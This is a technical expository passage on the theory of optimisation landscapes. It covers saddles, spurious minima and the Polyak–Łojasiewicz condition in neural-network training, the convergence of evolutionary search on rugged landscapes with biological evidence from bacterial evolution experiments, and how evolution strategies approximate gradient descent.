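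The result depends heavily on its assumptions. Choromanska and colleagues treat the inputs on different paths as independent random numbers, although thousands of paths share the same input. They also assume that whether a path is active does not depend on the input, that the sum of the squared weights is fixed, and that the network has few distinct weights, spread evenly over its connections. They themselves call the assumptions "possibly unrealistic". Kawaguchi's *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (2016) points out that both the training targets and the nonlinearity disappear from the simplified loss, so changing what the network is supposed to learn would not change this landscape. *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions* (2020), by Baskerville, Keating and colleagues, extended the calculation beyond ReLU units but described the original assumptions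 as very strong. According to *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023), researchers in more recent work no longer try to derive the link and use spin glasses only as a convenient model of complicated landscapes.

Counting stationary points is also not enough to predict where gradient descent will end. Gradient descent leaves most saddles, so the fact that they outnumber minima does not affect the endpoint. A few bad minima could still attract a large share of runs.

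Goodfellow and Vinyals (2015), in *Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems*, provide more direct evidence from trained networks. They measured the loss along the straight line from a network's starting weights to its trained weights. In most cases the loss fell smoothly, with no significant barrier. A convolutional network had one low barrier near the start, and a generative model had a poor local minimum on the line, which SGD had gone around. However, they tested only networks known to perform well, so the experiment could not show how often training fails for other networks.

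### Linear networks and small ReLU networks

Kawaguchi proved that, for deep linear networks with squared loss, every local minimum is a global minimum and every other stationary point is a saddle. The result holds for any number of layers of any width, provided the data satisfy some mild conditions, mainly that the inputs are not redundant and that a certain matrix computed from the data has distinct eigenvalues. With one hidden layer, all the saddles are strict, as in the two-weight network, which is the smallest case of the theorem.

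With two or more hidden layers, some saddles are non-strict. Adding a third weight, c, makes the loss ½(abc − 1)². Every second derivative is then zero at the origin, although the loss falls as soon as all three weights increase together. If each weight starts at δ = 0.01, gradient flow needs about 99 units of time for the output to reach 0.5, compared with 4.6 in the two-weight network. Near the origin, each weight grows at a rate proportional to its square, so the time needed is proportional to 1/δ instead of ln(1/δ). Gradient flow still reaches the origin from almost no starting points, because it preserves the differences a² − b² and b² − c², so the three weights must start with equal magnitudes to reach it.

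Kawaguchi extends the theorem to ReLU networks by keeping two of Choromanska and colleagues' assumptions, that every path is active with the same probability and that its activity is independent of the inputs and weights. Averaging over this activity turns the network into a linear one. In a real ReLU network, whether a unit is active depends on its inputs, and the conclusion is false without the independence assumption.

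Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, studied a very favourable task. A "student" network that sums the outputs of n ReLU units has to imitate a "teacher" of the same form with k units, whose weight vectors are mutually perpendicular and have length one. The inputs follow a normal distribution, and the loss is averaged over all possible inputs, so a shortage of data cannot cause spurious minima. Safran and Shamir proved that when n = k, spurious minima exist for every k from 6 to 20, even though a perfect solution also exists.

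To prove that these minima exist, Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent until it stopped at a point with clearly positive loss, an almost zero gradient and positive curvature in every direction. They then checked these values using arithmetic with guaranteed precision and bounded how fast the curvature could change nearby. This showed that a true local minimum with nonzero loss lay within two millionths of the stopping point. They also ran gradient descent 1,000 times for each combination of student and teacher sizes up to 20, and it ended in a spurious minimum more often as the two grew together.

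When the student had one more unit than the teacher, spurious minima became much rarer, though Safran and Shamir proved that some remain. With two or more extra units, gradient descent never ended in a spurious minimum. This qualifies the claim that large networks have no bad minima, because spare capacity helped rather than size itself. A network of 20 units did worse than one of 8 when each had only just enough units for its task.

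### The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition

A different approach is to look for a property of the loss that guarantees fast convergence without first classifying every stationary point. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition requires that, for some constant μ > 0,

½‖∇L‖² ≥ μ(L − L\*)

at every point of the region in question, where L\* is the lowest possible loss. The gradient may then vanish only where the loss is already minimal, so the region contains no saddles and no spurious minima.

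The rate follows from the descent lemma. With η = 1/ℓ, each step lowers the loss by at least ‖∇L‖²/(2ℓ), and by the PL condition this is at least (μ/ℓ)(L − L\*). Therefore

L(θₜ₊₁) − L\* ≤ (1 − μ/ℓ)(L(θₜ) − L\*)

and the excess loss shrinks by at least a constant factor at every step. If μ/ℓ is 0.01, for instance, 460 steps reduce it a hundredfold. Under gradient flow, the excess decays at least as fast as e^(−2μt).

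Polyak proposed the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition in 1963. Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt revived it in *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition* (2016) and showed that it is weaker than the main alternatives in use. In a retrospective, *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper* (2026), they recall that they were only looking for the simplest proof that gradient descent converges quickly on least-squares problems. According to *Smooth, globally Polyak-Łojasiewicz functions are nonlinear least-squares* (2026), the condition appears to be essentially necessary for convergence this fast on non-convex losses if the step size is constant.

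PL suits neural networks better than convexity does because it allows the minima to form a curved set. If a loss is convex, every point on the straight line between two minima is also a minimum. The minima of the two-weight network lie on a curve, and halfway between the minima at (2, ½) and (½, 2) the loss is about 0.16. Belkin (2021), in *Fit without fear*, argues that convexity, even close to a solution, therefore cannot explain why training works in networks with more weights than they need.

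In the two-weight network, the gradient is (ab − 1) times (b, a), and so

½‖∇L‖² = (a² + b²)L

The PL constant μ at each point is the squared distance from the origin, a² + b², and the condition fails only near the saddle. Gradient flow preserves a² − b², and a² + b² is always at least |a² − b²|. A run from (2, 0.1) therefore has μ ≥ 3.99 throughout, and its loss falls at least as fast as e^(−7.98t). For a run from (1, −0.99), which passes close to the saddle, this bound gives only μ ≥ 0.0199.

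### Very wide networks near their starting point

For a larger network, write the errors on n training outputs as a list r, so that L = ½‖r‖². Let J be the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every weight. By the chain rule ∇L = Jᵀr, and therefore

½‖∇L‖² = ½ rᵀ(JJᵀ)r ≥ λ_min L

where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the n-by-n matrix JJᵀ, known as the tangent kernel. If λ_min is positive throughout a region, the PL condition holds there with μ = λ_min and L\* = 0. In the two-weight network J is (b, a), and the kernel is the single number a² + b².

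The PL condition also limits how far gradient flow can travel, to at most √(2L(θ₀)/μ). If the condition holds in a ball around the starting point whose radius is larger than this distance, the run cannot leave the ball and must converge to zero loss inside it.

Width makes this possible. Replace the two-weight network with one that has m hidden units and the output

(a₁b₁ + … + aₘbₘ)/√m

and draw every weight from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one. The kernel is now the sum of all the squared weights divided by m, which is close to 2 at the start. For m = 10,000, the start is about 141 from the origin, which is still the only saddle. If the initial output happens to be zero, gradient flow travels a distance of at most about 0.71 before the loss vanishes, and the kernel hardly changes over so short a journey. The saddle still exists, but training never comes near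 it. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, show that wide nonlinear networks also satisfy this form of PL on most, but not all, of the weight space.

The small distance the weights move is also the main limitation of the argument. In the example, a typical weight of size 1 changes by about 0.005, so the hidden units compute almost the same features after training as before. The network fits its data by adding up thousands of tiny changes, much as a linear model would with fixed random features. The argument therefore does not cover training in which hidden units learn substantially new features. It also requires at least as many weights as training outputs, since otherwise JJᵀ has an eigenvalue of zero, and it does not cover small initial weights, because training then starts near the saddle.

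Recent results on transformers, the architecture behind current language models, are also local. *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers* (2026) studies an idealised limit of infinite depth and width and proves a PL inequality within a ball around well-chosen starting weights. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) analyses a training loss with only two parameters and proves a PL inequality in a particular region of that plane. Neither result shows that a transformer of ordinary size reaches a global minimum from an ordinary start.

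### Training that passes from saddle to saddle

Networks that start with very small weights can instead visit several saddles in turn. One example is two copies of the two-weight network side by side, one with target 1 and the other with target 0.2, with all four weights starting at 0.01. The first copy gets halfway to its target after about 4.6 units of time, and the second after about 19. In between, the combined network sits near the point (1, 1, 0, 0), a saddle where it has fitted the first target but not begun to fit the second. The loss stays near 0.52 at first, drops to 0.02, plateaus again, and then falls to zero.

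*Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes the same alternation of plateaus and sudden drops in larger networks, which seem to become more complex with each saddle they leave. Researchers have proved that this alternation occurs in certain linear networks and, for particular training data, in nonlinear networks with two layers. Whether it continues throughout training, especially in deeper networks, is an open problem. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) studies the first escape from a saddle and finds a bias towards low-rank weight matrices, which act along only a few independent directions. In the experiments in *Towards Understanding Gradient Flow Dynamics of Homogeneous Neural Networks Beyond the Origin* (2025), the pattern of near-zero weights that formed at the first saddle lasted until the next one.

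Batch noise does not seem to disrupt this sequence. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) models SGD as a random process and finds essentially the same saddle-to-saddle pattern. It also finds that the noise along a feature's direction peaks before the network has fully learned that feature. The exact derivation requires specially aligned and balanced weights, but experiments without these conditions agreed qualitatively.

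### Reaching zero loss is not reaching the same minimum

Even the strongest of these guarantees does not determine which minimum gradient descent reaches. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) proves that gradient descent converges to some point under the PL condition, but notes that this need not be the only minimiser. In the two-weight network, the starts (2, 0.1) and (0.1, 2) have the same PL guarantee but lead to different minima. Which minimum a method reaches depends on its implicit bias, which a convergence rate does not reveal. All the theorems also assume a fixed loss, so a change in the data or objective during training can undo the progress they guarantee.

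| Claim | Assumptions | Guarantee | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gradient becomes small | Loss has a lower bound; gradient changes at a limited rate; η ≤ 1/ℓ | Gradient no longer than ε at least once within about 1/ε² steps | The point may be a saddle, as from (1, −1) |
| Random starts avoid strict saddles | Smooth loss; η < 1/ℓ; start drawn from a continuous distribution | Zero probability of converging to a strict saddle | Escape can take exponential time; non-strict saddles can capture many starts |
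| Added noise speeds up escape | Gradient and Hessian change at limited rates; noise in every direction | No appreciable downward curvature after about 1/ε² steps, times powers of log d | The point may be a spurious minimum or a non-strict saddle |
| High-loss stationary points are mostly saddles | Random Gaussian loss, or a network with independent paths | Local minima have nearly the lowest loss | Small ReLU networks have spurious minima |
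| Deep linear networks have no spurious minima | Squared loss; mild conditions on the data | Every local minimum is global | Non-strict saddles with two or more hidden layers; false for ReLU networks in general |
| PL gives a geometric rate | PL holds wherever the run goes; η = 1/ℓ | Excess loss shrinks by at least a constant factor per step | PL fails near saddles |
| Very wide networks satisfy PL near the start | Great width; squared loss; at least as many weights as training outputs; start not too small | Training loss goes to zero | Leaves out substantial changes in hidden features |

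## Local optima and repeatability in evolutionary search

Gradient descent can settle in a local minimum that is not global because it only moves downhill. Evolutionary search can jump out of such minima, and a theorem guarantees that certain evolutionary algorithms eventually find the global optimum with probability one, however many local optima there are. But the theorem gives no useful bound on how long this takes, and runs that stop sooner may end at different local optima.

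### Finding the optimum eventually

An evolutionary algorithm is elitist if it never discards the best candidate it has found. Suppose that each candidate is a string of n bits, and that mutation flips each bit independently with probability 1/n. To turn a candidate into the global optimum, mutation must flip exactly the bits in which the two differ. This is least likely when all n bits differ, and even then it has probability p = n⁻ⁿ. The chance that t generations in a row miss the optimum is therefore at most

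(1 − p)ᵗ

which shrinks to zero as t grows. Once an elitist algorithm has found the optimum, it keeps it, which completes the proof.

In *Convergence Analysis of Canonical Genetic Algorithms*, Rudolph (1994) proved that genetic algorithms converge to the global optimum if they are elitist, meaning they always keep their best solution. He also proved that the standard, non-elitist version never converges to it, whatever the starting population, crossover method or objective. Mutations can produce the optimum but can also destroy it, so the algorithm repeatedly finds and loses it. In *Convergence of Evolutionary Algorithms in General Search Spaces*, Rudolph extended the convergence conditions for elitist algorithms to arbitrary search spaces. With real-valued weights, the target has to be a small region around the optimum, because a random mutation has zero probability of hitting an exact point.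 The elitist theorem does not cover the evolution strategy that Qiu and colleagues used on language models, because that strategy discards every perturbed copy.

The proof shows that the average waiting time is at most 1/p = nⁿ generations, which is 10²⁰⁰ for 100 bits. Guessing strings at random would take about 10³⁰ attempts on average. Random guessing that keeps the best string found so far also satisfies the theorem, so the guarantee does not show that an algorithm is better than blind search.

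### A gap of three bits

Theorists use the Jump function to study how long an algorithm waits at a local optimum. As *Better Runtime Guarantees Via Stochastic Domination* (2018) defines it, a string of n bits with m ones has fitness

m + k if m ≤ n − k or m = n, and n − m otherwise

where k is the width of a gap just below the optimum. With n = 100 and k = 3, fitness rises steadily to 100 at 97 ones, drops to 2 at 98 ones and 1 at 99, and then jumps to 103 when every bit is a one. Every string with 97 ones is a local optimum.

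Take single-parent search that never accepts a worse mutant. Starting from 50 ones, it reaches 97 in at most about 725 trials on average. To get any further, it must flip the three remaining zeros in one mutation and leave the 97 ones alone. By the formula in *Lower Bounds from Fitness Levels Made Easy* (2021), the probability of this is

p = (1/100)³ × (99/100)⁹⁷ ≈ 3.8 × 10⁻⁷

so the last step takes about 2.65 million trials on average. A run that has already waited a million trials is no closer to succeeding than one that has just arrived. Widening the gap by one bit multiplies the wait by 99. An algorithm that flips only one bit at a time never crosses the gap, as *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics* (2020) points out.

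Tripling the mutation rate to 3/100 cuts the average wait to about 710,000 trials. A larger population does not help much on its own. *An Exponential Lower Bound for the Runtime of the cGA* (2019) explains that standard algorithms with many parents and offspring still need at least about nᵏ trials if they rely on mutation at the usual rate.

Crossover can do far better if the population is diverse. Suppose two parents each have 97 ones and three zeros, with no zeros in the same position. Under uniform crossover, the child gets a one in all six of those positions with probability (½)⁶, or 1 in 64. If both parents have their zeros in the same positions, crossover gains nothing. Selection tends to reduce diversity, so the fastest methods deliberately preserve it. This reduces the running time to the order of n log n + 4ᵏ, where the second term is 64 for k = 3, as in this example.

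### How fast evolution strategies converge

For continuous weights, theorists study how quickly the distance to a minimum shrinks. If the mutation size σ stays fixed, progress stalls once most mutations overshoot, so practical evolution strategies adapt σ. A classic rule increases σ when more than a fifth of mutants are improvements and decreases it otherwise.

Suppose a model has d weights and its loss is r², the squared distance from a single minimum. When d is large, a random mutation is almost perpendicular to the direction of the minimum, with only about 1/√d of its length along that direction. The best mutation length is about 1.2r/√d, at which roughly 27% of mutants improve on their parent. Each trial then shortens the distance by a fraction of about 0.2/d on average, so halving it takes about 3.4d trials, or 340 for 100 weights and 3.4 million for a million weights. Gradient descent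 can halve the distance in a single step for any d.

At a given d, the distance still shrinks by a roughly constant factor per generation. Optimisation theorists call this linear convergence, because the logarithm of the distance falls in a straight line. The PL condition gives the same kind of rate for gradient descent. Gissler (2026) writes in *Linear convergence of evolution strategies to local minima* that the first proof covered single-parent search with the one-fifth rule on the squared-distance loss. Later proofs covered a class of strongly convex functions, which curve upwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction.

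These results apply beyond convex functions because the algorithm only compares losses. Replacing the loss by its logarithm or its cube leaves the ranking of candidates unchanged, so the same mutants survive. *Convergence rate of the (1+1)-evolution strategy on locally strongly convex functions* (2022) uses this invariance to extend its convergence rates to transformed losses. Gradient descent lacks this invariance because the transformation changes its step sizes.

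On more general functions, the guarantee is weaker. In *Global Convergence of the (1+1) Evolution Strategy to a Critical Point*, Glasmachers gives conditions under which single-parent search approaches a critical point (a generalised stationary point) from any start, but that point can be a saddle. In the two-weight network, mutation escapes the saddle at the origin easily, because about half of all small mutations give a and b the same sign and lower the loss. Escape is much harder if a saddle in a network of 100 weights curves down in one direction and up equally steeply in the other 99. A mutant then improves on the saddle only if it moves farther in the downward direction than in all the others combined. Fewer than one mutant in 10¹⁴ does so, whatever the value of σ, so single-parent search could get stuck there almost as if the saddle were a local minimum.

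CMA-ES, the leading evolution strategy for problems of small and moderate dimension, adapts both the size and the shape of its mutations, so that it takes longer steps in flat directions and shorter ones in steep directions. Gissler's 2024 thesis proved that it converges linearly on ellipsoidal functions, which include all quadratic functions with a single minimum. Proofs of this kind divide the distance to the minimum by the current step size and show that the ratio settles into a stable distribution. *Irreducibility of nonsmooth state-space models with an application to CMA-ES* (2024) studied when the resulting random process can reach every part of its state space, which was a step towards the proof. This proof method only works if scaling all candidates towards the minimum by the same factor leaves their ranking unchanged, which rules out functions with several local minima.

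Gissler's 2026 paper removes this restriction for a simpler strategy that adapts its step size but not the shape of its sampling distribution. Each generation, the strategy moves its centre towards a weighted average of the best samples. It increases the step size if that average is farther from the centre than random selection would produce. If the strategy starts close enough to a local minimum with a small enough step size, it converges linearly to that minimum with probability as close to one as desired. The probability cannot be exactly one, because a normally distributed mutation always has some chance of landing far away.

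The theorem's assumptions about the loss apply only in a neighbourhood of the minimum, which need not be the global one. Gissler illustrates this with the ten-dimensional Rastrigin function, a bowl covered in regular ripples. Runs that started 0.05 from a minimum with a step size of 0.01 converged at the predicted rate, both at the global minimum and at a worse one near (1, 1, 0, …, 0). Evolution strategies, like gradient descent, can therefore converge to spurious minima.

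The theorem requires a Hessian with only positive eigenvalues at the minimum, a small learning rate, and strongly damped changes in step size. At every minimum of the two-weight network, the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue along the flat direction, so the theorem does not apply to this network or to larger networks with continuous sets of minima. Adding the weight penalty (μ/2)(a² + b²) with μ = 0.01 raises the smaller eigenvalue from 0 to 0.02, and the theorem then applies.

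### Rugged landscapes

Biologists studied local optima long before anyone trained neural networks. In a fitness landscape, each point is a genotype, neighbouring genotypes differ by one mutation, and a peak is a genotype fitter than all its neighbours. Sewall Wright introduced this picture in 1932. *Evolutionary accessibility of random and structured fitness landscapes* (2023) quotes his concern that "selection will easily carry the species to the nearest peak", although innumerable other peaks may be higher.

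Several peaks can exist only if mutations interact. Suppose the weights of the two-weight network can only be 1 or −1, and each mutation flips one sign. The networks (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both have zero loss, while the two mixed networks have a loss of 2. Flipping one sign of (−1, −1) therefore raises the loss, but flipping the other as well returns it to zero. Biologists call this reciprocal sign epistasis, meaning that whether each mutation helps or harms depends on whether the other is present.

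In Stuart Kauffman's NK model, the parameter K sets the amount of interaction between sites. A genotype has N sites, each in one of two states. Each site's contribution to fitness depends on its own state and the states of K other sites. For each site, the model draws a random contribution for each of the 2ᴷ⁺¹ combinations of these states. A genotype's fitness is the average of its sites' contributions.

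With K = 0, the sites do not interact, and selection can improve each one separately until it reaches the only peak. With K = N − 1, any mutation redraws every site's fitness contribution, so neighbouring genotypes have unrelated fitnesses. Each genotype then has a 1/(N + 1) chance of being fitter than all N of its neighbours, which would make it a peak, so the landscape has 2ᴺ/(N + 1) peaks on average, or about 50,000 for 20 sites. According to *Analysis of Estimation of Distribution Algorithms and Genetic Algorithms on NK Landscapes* (2008), finding the global optimum is NP-complete when K is greater than 1, so probably no algorithm can do it quickly on every such landscape. Models like Kauffman's led biologists to expect that ruggedness would trap populations on local optima, as the review *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* recounts.

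### How populations cross valleys

Unlike elitist algorithms, small natural populations can lose fitness when a harmful mutation spreads by chance, a process called genetic drift. In the Moran model, a standard model of drift, a mutation that lowers fitness by 1% has a 0.6% chance of taking over a population of 100, compared with 1% for a mutation that has no effect on fitness. In a population of 1,000, the harmful mutation's chance falls to about 4 in ten million.

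Large populations can cross a fitness valley without the harmful intermediate ever taking over. A few individuals carry the first mutation at any time, and one of their descendants may acquire the second before the lineage dies out. A rough estimate for 10⁸ bacteria, with 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ mutations per DNA position per generation, shows how rarely this happens. About 0.04 new carriers of either single mutation appear in each generation. If carriers are 1% less fit than the rest, each leaves a lineage of about 100 cells in total, so a particular double mutant arises about once in a billion generations. The population is therefore very unlikely to cross one specific valley in a much shorter time, although a genome has a vast number of other possible pairs of mutations.

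Recombination can also bring together mutations from different individuals, as crossover does on the Jump function. A change of environment can turn a valley into a slope. The effect of population size varies between landscapes. *Impact of population size on early adaptation in rugged fitness landscapes* calculated the average height that populations reach early in adaptation on eight experimentally measured landscapes. Larger populations generally reached greater heights, but on two landscapes an intermediate size did best.

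### When even a local optimum is out of reach

In *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* (2019), Kaznatcheev challenges Wright's assumption that selection can easily reach the nearest peak. He calls a landscape easy if populations can find a local peak in a moderate number of steps, and hard if they cannot. On a hard landscape, a population could keep improving almost indefinitely even if the environment never changed.

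One of Kaznatcheev's constructions, which *Simulating Evolution on Fitness Landscapes represented by Valued Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2019) restates, builds such landscapes two sites at a time. Suppose selection always favours the fittest available mutant, and the population takes k steps to reach the peak from the genotype with every site at zero. Kaznatcheev adds two sites so that the population climbs the old landscape, flips the new sites, and then climbs a rearranged copy of the old landscape, taking 2(k + 1) steps in total. Two sites can take 2 steps, four can take 6, and six can take 14. With 100 sites, the walk takes about 2.3 × 10¹⁵ steps, although the start and the peak differ at no more than 100 sites. The landscape has no reciprocal sign epistasis and only one peak, so the delay isn't caused by the population getting trapped.

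In *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, Kaznatcheev (2013) proves that, for every K ≥ 2, there are NK landscapes with starting genotypes from which every uphill path to a local peak is exponentially long. A population starting there has no short uphill path, even if it does not always pick the fittest mutant. He also shows that finding a local peak in the NK model is as hard as any problem in PLS, a class of problems where the goal is to find a solution that no small change improves. Most computer scientists expect that some problems in PLS have no fast algorithm. If so, no form of evolution can quickly reach a local peak on every NK landscape, even by accepting harmful mutations or making large jumps.

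These hard landscapes are worst cases, like the chains of saddles that Du and colleagues built for gradient descent, and randomly drawn landscapes may be easy. Kaznatcheev calls the frequency of hard landscapes in nature an open empirical question. In *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014) study a different problem, how long evolution takes to find a target sequence that encodes a new function. They find that on many landscapes this time grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, even if selection favours the right direction over a broad region.

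### Paths and peaks on measured landscapes

Biologists can now measure small landscapes directly. Weinreich, Delaney and colleagues (2006), in *Darwinian Evolution Can Follow Only Very Few Mutational Paths to Fitter Proteins*, studied five mutations in the gene for beta-lactamase, an enzyme that breaks down penicillin-like antibiotics. Together, the mutations make a bacterium about 100,000 times more resistant to the antibiotic cefotaxime. The researchers built all 32 combinations and measured the resistance of each.

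Five mutations can occur in 120 orders, but every step increases resistance in only 18 of them. Weinreich and colleagues estimated how often evolution would follow each order, assuming that every mutation either spreads or disappears before the next one arises. If all beneficial mutations are equally likely to spread, four orders account for half of all cases. If mutations with larger benefits are more likely to spread, two orders account for half. The order matters partly because the mutation G238S makes the enzyme better at destroying the drug but less stable. Another mutation, M182T, restores stability, so it helps after G238S but does nothing useful in the original enzyme.

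Only one of these 32 genotypes is a peak, and every other genotype has at least one beneficial mutation available. A population restricted to these genotypes would therefore always reach the same endpoint, usually by one of a few routes. But this prediction is based on measured resistance rather than observed evolution, and it leaves out other mutations, genes acquired from other bacteria, and selection by other drugs.

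Sign epistasis can make evolution more or less predictable, as *Mutation supply and the repeatability of selection for antibiotic resistance* (2017) explains. It reduces the number of possible routes, but it can also create several fitness peaks, so different populations may end up on different peaks.

Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023), in *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, found many peaks on a much larger landscape. They edited nine DNA positions in an essential gene of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which gives 4⁹ = 262,144 possible variants. They grew the variants together in the antibiotic trimethoprim, in six parallel cultures, and estimated the fitness of 99.7% of them by using DNA sequencing to see which became more common. About 93% of these had a non-functional enzyme, and they focused their analysis on a connected network of 135,178 variants.

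The network had 514 peaks, of which 408 were less fit than the original gene and only 74 were classed as high. Papkou and colleagues simulated a million populations from random starting variants, and 76.5% reached a high peak, after an average of 5.6 mutations. In more detailed simulations with realistic population sizes and mutation rates, 73.1% did. High peaks were easy to reach because uphill paths led to them from most of the network. The median high peak was accessible from 69% of the variants, whereas the median low peak was accessible from only 28 variants. Papkou and colleagues call the set of variants that can reach a peak its basin of attraction, but these basins overlap heavily because a population can take uphill paths to different peaks from the same start.

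Another test simulated 1,000 populations from each of 1,000 starting variants. From 21% of the starts, no population reached a high peak. This is close to the overall failure rate of 23.5%, which suggests that the starting variant largely determined whether a population reached a high peak. Which high peak it reached was mostly chance. Populations from a single start reached a median of 31 different high peaks, and on average only 36% of them reached the most common one. In the terms defined earlier, the general level of fitness depended on history, while much of the variation in the final genotype came from randomness between runs with the same history.

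All the high peaks also had one of two chemically similar amino acids, aspartate or glutamate, at the same position in the enzyme. Some mutations found among these peaks protect against a chemically modified version of trimethoprim, but another does not. Two populations can therefore be similarly fit in the environment where they evolved but differ in a new one, just as two networks can perform similarly on their training data but differently on new data. The experiment covers only nine positions in one gene, so it cannot show whether whole genomes are as easy to navigate.

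### Lenski's twelve populations

In 1988, Richard Lenski began the best-known test of repeatability with living populations. He grew twelve populations of *E. coli* from a single bacterium, as Zimmer (2008) describes in *A New Step In Evolution*, and kept them in identical conditions. They feed on a limited supply of glucose. The medium also contains citrate, which the ancestor could not use in the presence of oxygen. All twelve adapted to glucose, and after 50,000 generations they grew on average roughly 70% faster than their ancestor.

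After about 15 years, one population also began to use the citrate. The other eleven still had not done so after 30 years, according to Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*. The single success could mean that citrate use requires an extremely rare mutation, which could have happened in any of the populations, or that earlier mutations had prepared this population for the change.

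To find out, Blount, Borland and Lenski revived frozen bacteria from different points in the population's history and let them evolve again (*Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, 2008). They found no cells that could use citrate among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells descended from 60 bacteria sampled in the first 15,000 generations. Bacteria from later generations were significantly more likely to evolve the ability. The researchers concluded that at least one preparatory mutation had appeared by generation 20,000, more than 10,000 generations before citrate use itself. Most replays from later samples also failed, so chance mattered as well as history. The ability to use citrate was path dependent by the definition given earlier.

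Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, dispute the emphasis on contingency. Their group had earlier selected directly for citrate use and obtained it from other *E. coli* strains within 12 to 100 generations. This is good evidence that the ability need not take decades to evolve, and that its rarity in Lenski's flasks depends partly on how he grows the bacteria. The result does not explain why later samples succeeded more often than earlier ones under the same replay conditions.

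Parallel evolution and dependence on history can also occur together. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* reports both in starving bacteria, where some mutations were beneficial only after others had occurred.

Lenski's populations ended up most alike in their fitness on glucose, the counterpart of equal loss, though their gains were similar rather than identical. They ended with different genomes, the counterpart of exact weights, and their growth rates alone cannot show whether they improved by the same mechanism. They also did not all behave alike in the environment where they evolved, since only one could eat the citrate that had been in every flask from the start.

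## When evolution approximates gradient descent

Some evolutionary methods move along the gradient on average without calculating it. Evolution strategies follow the gradient of a slightly altered loss, and single-parent search follows the gradient of the original loss if its mutations are small enough. Biologists have a similar equation for natural selection. These results cover only the average direction of a step, so two methods that share it can still end in different places.

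### The smoothed loss

An evolution strategy scores copies of the network scattered around the current weights, and its steps improve the average score of such copies. Let the reward be F = −L and let ε be a vector of independent standard normal numbers. The average is then

J(θ) = E[F(θ + σε)]

which Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, describe as a blurred version of F. To find its gradient, write each copy as x = θ + σε. Moving θ slightly does not change the reward F(x) at any given x, only the probability density of drawing that x. Differentiating the normal density multiplies it by (x − θ)/σ², which equals ε/σ, and therefore

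∇J(θ) = (1/σ) E[F(θ + σε) ε]

Averaging F(θ + σεₙ)εₙ/σ over N randomly perturbed copies estimates this gradient without any derivative of F. The update that Qiu and colleagues used on language models also subtracts the mean reward and rescales the result. Subtracting a constant from every reward reduces the noise but leaves the expected direction unchanged, because ε has mean zero.

If the constant is F(θ), each copy contributes

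[F(θ + σε) − F(θ)]/σ · ε

This is the measured slope in a random direction, multiplied by that direction. ES is therefore a randomised version of the finite-difference method for estimating derivatives. *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) shows that leaving out the subtraction adds only a random error, which shrinks as 1/√N.

For the two-weight network, the blurred loss is

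½(ab − 1)² + (σ²/2)(a² + b²) + σ⁴/2

Blurring adds a penalty on large weights, and with σ = 0.1 this is the earlier penalty with μ = 0.01. Starting from (2, 0.1), ES with many copies and a small learning rate therefore ends near (0.995, 0.995) instead of (2.06, 0.49). Smoothing can favour flat regions in larger networks too.

Smoothing can also remove local minima. Gissler's evolution strategies converged to a worse minimum on the Rastrigin function, which has ripples one unit apart. Smoothing the function with σ = 0.5 reduces the ripples' height by more than 99% and leaves a single minimum, at the centre. With σ = 0.01, the initial step size in Gissler's runs, the ripples keep 99.8% of their height.

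The blurred gradient approaches the true one as σ shrinks, but larger networks can need a smaller σ. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) constructs a function for which the two gradients differ by about 0.8ℓσ√d, where ℓ is an upper limit on how fast the gradient changes and d is the number of weights. For this gap to vanish as networks grow, σ must shrink faster than 1/√d.

### How closely one step follows the gradient

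Even if the average direction is right, a single ES step can be almost perpendicular to the gradient. Suppose the reward is linear in the weights, and split each perturbation εₙ into a component uₙ along the gradient and a perpendicular part, as *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) does. The reward depends only on uₙ, so the normalised score Zₙ is approximately uₙ. The step is proportional to the average of uₙεₙ. Its component along the gradient is the average of uₙ², which is about 1. In each of the d − 1 perpendicular directions, random products of size about 1 partly cancel and leave about 1/√N. Together, these leftovers have a length of about √(d/N), and so

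cos² ≈ N/(N + d)

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the step and the gradient. (Hoy and colleagues derive (N + 2)/(d + N + 1) as the limit for noise-free rewards.) With 10,000 perturbations and a million weights, the cosine is about 0.1, which is an angle of 84 degrees. With the 30 perturbations and eight billion weights of Qiu and colleagues' largest run, it is about 0.00006.

A poorly aligned step can still make progress because its component along the gradient is as large as if there were no noise. The perpendicular part does not change the loss at all to first order. It does harm only through curvature, by carrying the weights up the sides of a valley, and a smaller learning rate reduces this harm faster than it reduces the progress. Suppose the loss is quadratic, with the same upward curvature in k directions and none in the others. The best ES step then lowers the loss by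 about

N/(N + k + 1)

times as much as the best gradient step. For N = 10,000 and a million weights, this is 1% if every direction is curved, but 91% if only 1,000 are. The cosine is 0.1 in both cases. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) gives a convergence guarantee with the same dependence on N for ES with a cheaper kind of perturbation. It allows a learning rate of up to 1/(ℓ(1 + C²/N)), where C measures the noise of a single perturbation.

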